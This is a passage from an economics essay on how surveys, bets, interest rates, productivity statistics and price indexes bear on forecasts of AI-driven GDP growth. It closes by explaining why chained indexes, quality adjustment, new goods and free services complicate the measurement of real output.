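The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, reports that many of the economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, trade wars, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. These reasons are strong for the years to 2029, because firms would have almost no time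 to adopt machines that appear only at the end of the decade.

GDP growth also understates how much change the economists expect. In the rapid scenario, they expect workforce participation to fall from about 62 percent of adults to 55 percent by 2050. Output per hour would then grow 4 percent a year in the late 2040s, twice as fast as now. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which also allow for full automation, show that slow growth for decades is at least a coherent possibility.

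There is a stronger case that respondents anchored on historical data in their forecasts for the later period, fifteen years or more after the machines arrive. Karger and colleagues themselves suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

The economists' GDP forecast for the rapid scenario also looks low beside their other answers. For the late 2040s, their medians are TFP growth of 2.5 percent a year and a labour share of 45 percent. By the growth accounting in the opening section, with labour shrinking by half a percent a year, GDP would grow at the forecast 3.5 percent only if the capital stock grew about 2.2 percent a year. That is much slower than output, even though the AI boom would have made capital more useful. If capital merely kept pace with output, GDP would grow about 5 percent a year. The medians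 come from different people, so they need not fit together exactly.

A survey of the public shows a similar gap. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran their model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, or average annual growth of about 3.7 percent over 2025–2029. When Karger and colleagues asked the public for a growth rate directly, the median answer was 2.4 percent. The surveys were half a year apart, and the model's generous supply of capital raises the 3.7 percent figure, but people still seem to make bolder forecasts when asked about AI than when asked about GDP.

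The low figures probably do not hide a boom in the 2030s, although the survey asked about growth only in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 and so would have missed one that ended by 2045. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, compared with $80,610 in 2023. That is a rise of 0.8 percent a year, to a level only 7 percent above their overall forecast. Greater inequality could keep some of a boom's gains from reaching the median household, but it could hardly hide a large boom.

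On balance, the forecasts for 2030 seem sound, but the range for the late 2040s seems too narrow. A typical upper limit of 7 percent largely excludes the outcomes that several models discussed earlier produce once machines can do most work.

### More recent forecasts

AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, but growth forecasts have barely changed. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, yet its economic forecasts were almost the same. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five people in every group thought that life in late 2030 would not be very different from life in 2026, though this question was not about GDP.

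Professional forecasters looking one or two years ahead treat AI mainly as a source of investment spending. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect American growth to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027 because AI investment will grow more slowly, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) also expect continued growth, and they think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession. These forecasts are of little use for predicting what happens if AI starts to replace labour on a large scale, because they cover a short period and assume the present growth regime continues.

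### The 2026 growth bet

People can answer a survey carelessly without losing anything, but bettors lose money if their forecast is wrong, and both sides must agree on exactly what would count as being right. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet made in August on the social network X. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on very fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033.

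The two sides measure growth from the previous peak, meaning the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Suppose GDP per person falls 12 percent in a crisis and then rises 16 percent in a year. That rise is more than 15 percent, but it leaves GDP per person only 2 percent above its old peak, so MacAskill's side does not win.

Under another rule, the bet counts only human beings as people, even if statistical agencies add AI systems to the population. Including AI systems could make GDP per person fall sharply during a boom, because GDP would be divided by a much larger population.

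If official figures show that the growth condition has been met, the bet settles immediately, and later revisions do not reopen it. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Neither side has put money aside, so each relies on the other's reputation.

Some published scenarios reach the threshold. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme case, GDP grows by 16.6 percent in the year to January 2030 (15.4 log points). Population growth is too small to bring the per-person figure below 15 percent, so MacAskill's side would win. In the substantial case, growth stays well below the threshold.

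The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since joined MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson the sceptical side, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relays an account by the economist Arnold Kling. In that account, Moll stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. Hanson's sequence of growth modes ends with an economy that doubles in weeks, but most of his projected dates for that are well after 2033.

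Similar bets go back to 2023. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI workers to multiply far faster than people can, bet against Ted Sanders that gross world product or world energy use would exceed 130 percent of its previous peak in some year before 2043. He then bet on gross world product alone against the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, on Bet On It, describes both bets, which were also at 4 to 1. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, and asks how output could soar when a building permit can take a decade.

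### Why 4 to 1 does not mean 20 percent

At odds of 4 to 1, someone who stakes $1 on fast growth wins $4 if it happens. The bet breaks even when the probability of fast growth, p, is 20 percent, because then 4p = 1 − p. If dollars are worth the same to both sides in every outcome, MacAskill's side must think the probability is above 20 percent and Moll's side must think it is below.

However, an extra $40,000 matters less to someone who has become rich, and people who expect an AI boom expect to be richer in it. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already spends, and that the person would spend k times as much in a boom as otherwise. The $4 is then worth only 4/k, and the break-even probability becomes k/(k + 4).

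| Spending in a boom, compared with no boom | Break-even probability at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.885 times | 18% |
| The same | 20% |
| 1.3 times | 25% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 4 times | 50% |

At odds of 4 to 1, someone who expected to spend twice as much in a boom would need to think it had at least a 33 percent chance before betting on it, which is higher than the 20 percent implied by the odds. The same arithmetic makes the bet more attractive to a sceptic, who would pay out only in a boom, when money would be easier to spare.

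The correction can also go the other way. The first row of the table uses the 11.5 percent fall in cognitive wages from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. An office worker whose pay would fall that much could treat a bet on fast growth as insurance and take it at a probability of 18 percent, or lower if the job might disappear. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. Their value therefore depends on how much good the money could do during a boom, not on how rich he has become.

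Linking the stakes to consumer prices does not solve this problem, because the things $40,000 buys would still matter less to a richer person. Barnett and his opponents came closer to a solution by setting the stakes as a fixed amount of shares in large American companies. If share prices rose in a boom by as much as the bettors' spending did, the two effects would cancel and the break-even probability would return to 20 percent. But share prices might rise less than spending, for instance if most of the gains went to private companies or to new firms outside the index.

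People who bet on explosive growth and won might never collect if AI caused a catastrophe after a short boom. Someone who expected both the boom and the catastrophe could therefore decline the bet even though they thought explosive growth was likely.

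## How the start of faster growth would show in data

GDP measures what the economy has already produced, so a bet on it can be settled only after the growth has happened. If a regime of faster growth began, other figures should move sooner, because investors and firms act on what they expect.

### The likely order of events

Asset prices should move first, since they adjust as soon as traders' expectations change. Investment should follow as firms order chips, buildings and power stations. AI services should then get cheaper, firms should use more of them in place of labour, and capital should earn a larger share of income. Growth in productivity and GDP should pick up last.

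In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft paper on AI in the national accounts, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) recommend watching two of the middle steps. One is the rental price of AI capital, or what a firm pays to use software, trained models and computers for a period. The other is the share of income that this capital earns. The price is the earlier signal because it falls as AI production becomes more efficient, even before other industries respond. If the rental price halves relative to wages, the ratio of AI capital's income to labour's changes by a factor of 2^(σ−1), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour. The ratio rises by 41 percent if σ is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent if σ is 0.5.

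Capital's share of income responds slowly, because firms must reorganise their work before they can use much AI. It is also hard to interpret, because a company that rents AI through the cloud records the rental as an ordinary running cost, and the capital income appears in the cloud provider's accounts. A handful of frontier companies also do most of the investing, so a rise in the share may reflect only those companies.

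### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that information technology was about to raise growth sharply. If information capital can easily replace other inputs, its share of spending grows as it gets cheaper, and its rapid improvement adds more to total growth. This is the reverse of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards the sectors that improve slowly.

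He concluded that the singularity was not near. The table shows his six tests, as listed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, with data from around that time and the most recent data.

| Sign of a singularity | Around 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | most estimates at or below 1 | no timely estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | 1.5% a year, 2007–2019 | 2.3% a year since 2019 |
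| Capital share rises | rising slowly | still rising |
| Capital grows faster than output | – | not tracked |
| Information capital's share rises | equipment below its early-2000s share, software and research rising | equipment back to that share, software and research still rising |
| Unmeasured productivity growth rises | no regular data | no regular data |

The Stanford researchers dropped the fourth test because it is unclear whether the ratio of capital to output would rise or fall. The ratio might rise at first, if capital accumulates before it raises output much, but it should fall once machines do all the work and each unit of capital produces more. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, capital is worth two years of output, compared with almost three in the United States today.

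The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added other series and now tracks twelve. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. A series counts as mild evidence if it lies above the 80th percentile of the values expected from its pre-2020 behaviour, and as strong evidence if it lies above the 95th. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve series would lie above the 80th percentile.

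Six is more than that, but the researchers hold each pre-2020 trend flat from 2010, so a share that has climbed steadily for decades scores highly even if it has not sped up. Both strong ratings, for the capital share and for the share of software and research in the capital stock, are of this kind.

A newer test for machines that make machines tracks the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, at the factory and throughout its supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent, the industry could reproduce itself without labour. The share is flat or slightly falling, which is good evidence that the fully automated regime has not started.

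### What interest rates would show

Real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) offer an earlier test, because they depend on what people expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out that people have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to be dead, so lenders would demand a higher return.

The Euler equation, which describes how people choose between spending now and later, makes this precise. In a simple form it is

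r = ρ + m + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. The factor γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and the earlier betting example assumed a γ of 1. With the same γ, ρ at 1 percent and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives about 31.

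Those figures assume that everyone is certain. Suppose instead investors see a 10 percent chance that 30 percent growth will start in 15 years. If the boom came, people would be spending 38 times as much when a thirty-year bond matured as they would have without the boom, and each dollar would be worth one thirty-eighth as much to them. The bond's price today should fall by about 10 percent as a result. Spread over thirty years, that raises its yield by only a third of a percentage point. A 50 percent chance would raise it by 2.2 points, and certainty by about 12. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of a boom, but they do little to show that investors rule one out.

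Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen somewhat. The Stanford tracker lists the ten-year real yield as mild evidence, since it is elevated but not clearly outside its historical range. Short-term real rates are low. The Federal Reserve's policy rate was 3.75 to 4 percent in early December 2026, when consumer prices had risen about 3.5 percent in a year.

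Cross-country evidence gives the test some support. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that Chow and colleagues found higher medium-term real rates in countries with higher expected and actual growth. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relation, so the result depends on the choice of data. It also comes from ordinary differences in growth, which are much smaller than a jump to 30 percent.

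Andrews and Farboodi also examined American bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should have risen if good news about AI meant faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the Euler equation with γ = 2, the fall in yields implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by 0.098 percentage points.

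Better AI seems unlikely to make investors expect slower growth, and interest rates could fall for other reasons. The gains might go mostly to wealthy people who save much of their income, or AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. One model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) has growth rising from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households also save more, because they compete for wealth before AI arrives, yet expectations of AI still push interest rates up. Because reasonable models predict opposite effects on rates, the level of rates alone is weak evidence about growth.

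Interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to expected growth. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"* cites a Dallas Fed estimate that bond sales by large technology companies, more than $300 billion so far, affect the market like a rise of over 10 percent in the supply of long-term government debt. Government borrowing also raises rates. A Reuters columnist attributes part of a recent rise in yields to an oil shock. If only a few investors expect a boom, they may lack the money to move such a large market or the patience to hold a bet for decades.

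### American growth in 2025 and 2026

Official figures are easier to interpret, but they swing widely from quarter to quarter and are revised as better data arrive. The third-quarter figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The others come from earlier bureau releases, Fox Business's *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter* and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

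| Quarter | GDP growth, earlier estimate | GDP growth, later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2025, second | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 2025, third | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 2025, fourth | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2026, first | – | 2.1% |
| 2026, second | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 2026, third | 3.4% | 4.3% |

These annual rates average 2.5 percent. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) shows a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter of 2026.

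The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, then revised the figure to 4.9 percent. Hours worked did not rise. Over the whole year productivity grew 2.4 percent, but the figure was 5.0 percent for non-financial corporations and −0.1 percent for manufacturing, so whether the data show a boom or stagnation depends on the series. Earlier in 2026 the Bureau had reported 5.2 percent for the third quarter of 2025. It now describes 4.9 percent as the highest rate since 2020, so it must have cut the 2025 figure.

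Productivity growth is clearly faster than in the decade before the pandemic. KfW Research (2026), part of a German state bank, puts it at 2.3 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, up from about 1.4 percent before generative AI. That only returns growth to its long-run average, and AI may not be the cause. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that firms kept output growing at its old pace while adding far fewer hours, which could mean that technology was replacing labour. But capital also grew more slowly, which would be strange if firms were replacing workers with machines. They may instead have been shedding staff they no longer needed after the pandemic.

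### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP because companies build data centres or because people use AI to produce more, but only the second kind of growth can continue after the building boom ends.

Imports reduce the first effect. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP does not change. The bureau's third-quarter release lists investment first among the contributors to growth and also reports rising imports, but it does not show data centres separately.

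The forecasts that Wachter and Wachter cite imply that the five largest technology companies will invest about $380 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, or 1.2 percent of a $32 trillion economy. This would add roughly 0.6 percentage points to growth if half of it goes on imports, and 0.3 if three quarters does. These figures are probably too high, because some of the money pays for higher prices. Asia Business Daily cites a 17-fold rise in the price of memory chips in a year. Some of the spending also takes place abroad, and builders and electricians would otherwise have worked on something else.

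Spending on data centres adds to economic growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If companies spend the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their investment will add nothing to growth in 2027.

The gain from using AI is harder to measure. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI's share of American working hours rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If people got 20 percent more done in the hours they used AI, this rise would have added about 0.3 percent to output. That is similar to the low estimate for construction, and the data predate most firms' use of AI agents.

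Bontadini and colleagues attribute about half of American productivity growth, and half of its speed-up since 2017, to making and using software. That speed-up began years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot explain all of it.

### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures don't prove that a technology is failing. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain that firms adopting a major technology must also invest in retraining staff, redesigning jobs and organising their data. Most of this investment never appears in GDP, although the hours spent on it are counted, so measured productivity at first falls below true productivity. Later the investment raises output, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity because statisticians count the extra output but not the hidden capital that helped to produce it.

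Suppose the hidden investment equals 2 percent of output and grows 50 percent a year. Measured GDP growth is then 1 percentage point too low. If the hidden capital built up so far earns 1 percent of income and grows 20 percent a year, it adds 0.2 points to measured TFP growth, leaving it 0.8 points too low overall. Some years later, the investment might be 4 percent of output and growing only 5 percent a year, while the capital earns 5 percent of income and still grows 20 percent. The investment then lowers measured TFP growth by 0.2 points and the capital raises it by 1 point, so it is 0.8 points too high.

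Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, and he thinks the economy is leaving the investment phase and has reached the upward part of the J-curve (Fortune, 2026). But KfW Research cites a study which found that large corporate investments in AI do not yet show up in national productivity. Both readings fit the J-curve, which allows for weak growth followed by strong growth but does not specify when the change happens. To test the J-curve, economists would need to measure the hidden investment directly. If Brynjolfsson is right about the timing, current productivity figures may overstate the underlying improvement.

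### How many quarters it would take

The number of quarters needed to detect faster growth depends on how large the change is compared with normal fluctuations. If growth typically strays s percentage points from its average and the new regime raises that average by d points, the number is roughly

(2.8 × s / d)².

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of a result significant at the 5 percent level. For the seven quarters in the table above, s is 1.8, and typical revisions of about 0.6 points raise it to 1.9. In Hamilton's model of 1947–2004, s is 3.3.

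| New average growth (old average 2%) | Quarters needed if s = 1.9 | Quarters needed if s = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29 | 86 |
| 4% | 8 | 22 |
| 5% | 4 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 |

These figures are minimums, because good and bad quarters tend to come in runs, which makes each one less informative, and a single very strong quarter may be a rebound, as in the summer of 2020. On the same assumptions, the seven quarters since the start of 2025 are compatible with an underlying growth rate of about 1 to 4 percent. Sustained growth of 10 percent has plainly not begun, but the underlying rate could already have risen from 2 to 3 percent without anyone being able to confirm it.

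More quarters of data would show that average growth had risen, but not whether the rise would last. American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, during and after the internet boom, and then slowed by roughly half. Those 36 quarters were enough to pass the test for 3 percent growth at the smaller value of s. The source of growth would be more informative than its duration. If data-centre spending levelled off and productivity kept growing at 4 percent a year in industries that use AI but do not produce it, a construction boom could not explain the growth.

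## What real GDP records when prices collapse and new goods appear

Every test for faster growth so far has taken the official figures as given. To build those figures, statisticians have to add together very different goods, using price as the common measure. AI makes this harder because its price is collapsing, its quality keeps changing, and many people use it for free.

### How a chained index works

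If an economy makes 10 percent more bread and 50 percent more software, its growth is between 10 and 50 percent, depending on how much weight each good gets. The simplest method values every year's output at the prices of one fixed year, but it fails badly when a price collapses. Suppose a good accounts for 2 percent of all spending and its price falls 90 percent a year. People keep spending the same amount on it, so they buy ten times as much each year, and nothing else changes. At the original prices, the economy grows 18 percent in the first year, 153 percent in the second and 604 percent in the third. At third-year prices, growth in the first year is only 0.02 percent.

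A chained index compares only neighbouring years and then multiplies the yearly results together. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses a version called a chained Fisher index, as Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, explain. For each pair of years, statisticians calculate growth at the earlier prices and again at the later prices, then take the geometric mean of the two. A similar formula is easier to work out by hand:

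growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (average share of spending × growth of quantity),

where growth is in logarithms and the share is the average of the two years. A tenfold rise in quantity is 2.3 in logarithms, so a good with a steady 2 percent of spending adds 2.3 × 2, or 4.6 points.

The good's share of spending need not stay at 2 percent. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between this good and everything else is 0.5, people buy only 3.2 times as much at the lower price, and their spending on the good falls by 68 percent.

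| | Spending share holds (σ = 1) | Spending share shrinks (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in quantity each year | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Share of spending after one year | 2% | 0.64% |
| Share of spending after two years | 2% | 0.20% |
| Growth added in the first year | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Growth added in the second year | 4.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Growth added in the third year | 4.6 points | 0.15 points |

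In the right-hand column, the good becomes a thousand times cheaper in three years but adds little more than 2 points to growth in total, however long its price keeps falling. This is how the weak-link effect appears in the statistics, and why vast technical progress can coexist with ordinary GDP growth.

Real GDP can show an AI boom if AI keeps finding new uses, so that people go on spending the same share of their money on it. In that case, shown in the left-hand column, AI adds 4.6 points to growth every year. If the share shrinks, statisticians move weight towards whatever AI has not changed, and AI adds less. The lower figure is still roughly right as a measure of what buyers gain, because people who spend less and less on something as it gets cheaper do not value the extra units much.

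GDP in dollars leaves out consumer surplus (the difference between what a good is worth to its buyers and what they pay), as critics often complain, but growth in real GDP includes most of the surplus that buyers gain when an existing good gets cheaper. This is why the good in the right-hand column adds to growth while spending on it falls.

A Fisher index calculated once a year overstates growth when a price falls 90 percent in a year. If the share stays constant, it gives 9.6 percent growth in the first year, while monthly steps would give about 4.7 percent. If σ is 0.5, it gives 2.4 percent in the first year and 0.8 percent in the second, while monthly steps would give about 1.4 and 0.4 percent. The difference is negligible for ordinary price changes.

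### Quality change and the price of light

A steady share of GDP doesn't show that growth estimates miss a sector's innovation. The good in the left-hand column above has a steady share and still adds 4.6 points a year. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* recalls the economist Martin Feldstein's observation that telecoms' share of GDP hardly changed, even though smartphones came to have thousands of times the processing power of the biggest computers of the 1960s. Feldstein took this as a sign that growth estimates miss much of the innovation, but they would do so only if the price index were wrong.

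Statisticians usually measure real output by dividing spending by a price index rather than by counting quantities. If the index falls too slowly, they understate real output by the same proportion. This happens most easily when a product improves and they treat the new version as the old one at a higher price.

Nordhaus measured the effect for lighting in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) by pricing light itself rather than candles, lamps and bulbs. A thousand lumen-hours, about what a modern household bulb gives in 75 minutes, cost some 40 cents by candle in 1800 and about an eighth of a cent by fluorescent bulb in 1992, a more than 300-fold fall. Over the same period, a conventional index, which follows the prices of the things people buy to make light, rose three- to fivefold. It overstated the change in price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or roughly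 3.6 percent a year.

Lighting is an extreme case and a small part of anyone's budget. If it made up 1 percent of spending, the error would have lowered measured growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year. The study is strong evidence that conventional methods can miss almost all of a technical revolution in one product, but it can't show how much they miss in the economy as a whole.

The main remedy is hedonic adjustment, in which statisticians estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a product and compare prices for the same set of features. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives the example of computers in the US consumer price index. By 2018, hardly anyone still wanted a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model, but one would have cost three quarters less than in 2005.

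### Deflating AI services

Most researchers describe an AI model's features by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

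Other ways of holding quality constant give very different results. The last column of the table applies each one to the same spending, which grows 145 percent in a year. This matches Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of the growth in the American AI sector's value added in 2025.

| What the index follows | Fall in price per year | Implied rise in real output |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own listed price (Zhu) | 7% | 2.6 times |
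| All listed prices, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | 40% | 4.1 times |
| Cost of a given benchmark performance (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80–90% | 12 to 25 times |
| Cost of a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% | 32 times |
| Cheapest model at each level of performance, allowing for longer answers (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 39 times |

The periods differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled about 21,000 listed prices. An index that follows each model's own price misses most of the decline, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. They release a better one at a similar price, and the index doesn't count the improvement. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025), like Roodman and Bye, tracks the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. Those figures apply to a buyer who always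 switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu's adjusted index covers the whole range of models, including expensive ones that people still use.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, because if test questions leak into training data, scores rise without any gain in usefulness. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that hold the capability scale together as possibly contaminated. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of models. But a price index also depends on the distances between models, and in two of three statistical treatments the estimated price fall shrank by 0.4 to 0.5 a year in logarithms, or about half or more.

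Price per unit of text also differs from price per job. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Korinek and McKelvey found that the price per token fell 35-fold a year at constant performance, but they lowered this to 16-fold because answers were getting 2.2 times as long each year. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, though the data are thin, and the amount of text per task was measured only once, in mid-2026.

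An index that follows each model's own price understates the growth of AI output, while one built on contaminated or irrelevant benchmarks overstates it. Conversable Economist adds that extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond some point, so a twentyfold rise in quality-adjusted output need not make it twenty times as valuable to them.

Much of this error does not affect GDP. Suppose a law firm buys AI and statisticians underestimate how much it received. They record too little output for the AI company and too little input for the law firm, so they understate the value added by the first and overstate the value added by the second, and the two errors cancel. A wrong AI price index distorts GDP only when AI is sold to households, governments or foreign buyers, or when companies count it as investment. In other cases, it leads statisticians to attribute productivity growth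 to the wrong industry.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper limit by assuming that every improvement in AI passes straight into final output. On that assumption, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. These figures depend heavily on the yearly Fisher formula, since averaging the spending shares instead, as in the hand calculation above, gives about 0.6 and 1.4 points from the same data. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that the error today is large enough to matter for headline growth, and they accept earlier research which found that mismeasurement of computers and the internet was too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Actual growth is therefore not 10 percent when official growth is 2 or 3 percent. They expect a bigger problem later because AI may replace people, whereas computers needed people to operate them, which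 limited how much output could go unmeasured.

Statistical agencies have moved slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in the consumer price index by following the same products over time, without hedonic adjustment, according to Zhu. Its researchers have tried hedonic models for cloud computing, but only as an exploration. The OECD has built quality-adjusted indicators in which AI prices fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 58 percent a year. The 2025 edition of the international standard for national accounts lists AI as a separate type of software, which should make the spending easier to find but doesn't supply a price index for it.

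### Goods with no earlier price

A wholly new good had no price last year, so statisticians can't calculate how much its price has changed. They usually add it to the index in its second period, which means they record later price cuts but not what buyers gained when the good first appeared.

In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed treating a new good as if it had already been on sale at a price so high that nobody bought it. Its arrival then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. Jerry Hausman applied this kind of reasoning to mobile phones. Korinek and McKelvey cite his finding that the telecoms part of the consumer price index rose about 2.3 points a year too fast because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

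The trouble is that nobody observes the imaginary price, so it has to come from an assumed demand curve. Under one standard assumption, a constant elasticity of substitution σ between the new good and everything else, a good that takes a share s of spending makes buyers better off by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)).

For a good that accounts for 2 percent of spending, the gain is 0.5 percent if σ is 5, 2 percent if σ is 2 and 4 percent if σ is 1.5. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, because people could then hardly do without the good at any price. Estimates of what a new good is worth can therefore differ severalfold even when they use the same sales figures.

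When statisticians miss new goods, measured growth is too low. This error is partly offset because some new products drive out old ones that people liked, and statisticians don't record that loss. Oi (1996), in *The Welfare Implications of Invention*, also warns against judging invention by its successes, because people remember the novelties that survived and forget failures such as flavoured ketchup. New goods have been arriving for centuries, and if the resulting error is steady, it lowers the growth rate by the same amount in every period and cannot hide an acceleration. AI would make the problem worse only if new products began to arrive faster or mattered more.

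### New products and long-run welfare

Over long periods, the omission may matter much more than these percentages suggest. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is the horse. Its economists would find, as economists do today, that each additional horse adds less to people's happiness than the one before.

Suppose c units of any good give a person c/(1 + c) units of wellbeing, and wellbeing adds up across goods. One horse gives 0.5, nine horses give 0.9, and no number of horses can give more than 1. One unit each of nine different goods gives 4.5. If the Horde's economists considered only horses, they might wrongly conclude that growth has little left to offer. Provided the new goods sell for the same price as a horse, a chained index would show the same ninefold rise in consumption whether people went from one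 horse to nine horses or to one each of nine different goods.

Growth models that treat consumption as a single quantity make the same mistake as the Horde's economists. According to the abstract of Trammell's paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), such models typically understate the welfare benefits of growth and overstate how far people will shift from consumption to other things they value as they grow richer.

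Trammell's argument also applies to interest rates. In the Euler equation of the previous section, growth raises interest rates because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. In the example, a ninth purchase at the price of a horse is worth only a twenty-fifth as much at the margin as the first if horses are the only good, but just as much as the first if there are nine goods to choose from. People who expect attractive new products therefore have more reason to save for them, so a coming boom might raise interest rates less than the equation predicts.

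The argument is a good reason to distrust any claim that very rich societies would gain almost nothing from further growth, but it doesn't provide a figure to add to GDP. Nobody can infer from today's purchases how much people will value products that don't exist yet, and later inventions may be worth less than earlier ones.

### Free services and GDP-B

When a company offers a chatbot for free, GDP includes the company's investment and any advertising it sells, but not the value users get from the chatbot. GDP therefore understates output, and it understates growth whenever the value of free services rises faster than the rest of the economy.

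GDP-B is an attempt by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors to count the benefits. Brynjolfsson (2025) defines a consumer's total income as

T = pq + wz,

where p and q are the prices and quantities of market goods, z is the amount of the free service and w is what a unit of it is worth to the user. Before the service exists, z is zero. The growth of T, after deducting ordinary inflation, is GDP-B growth. If market income rises from 100 to 102 and a new free service is worth 0.5, GDP-B grows 2.5 percent instead of 2.

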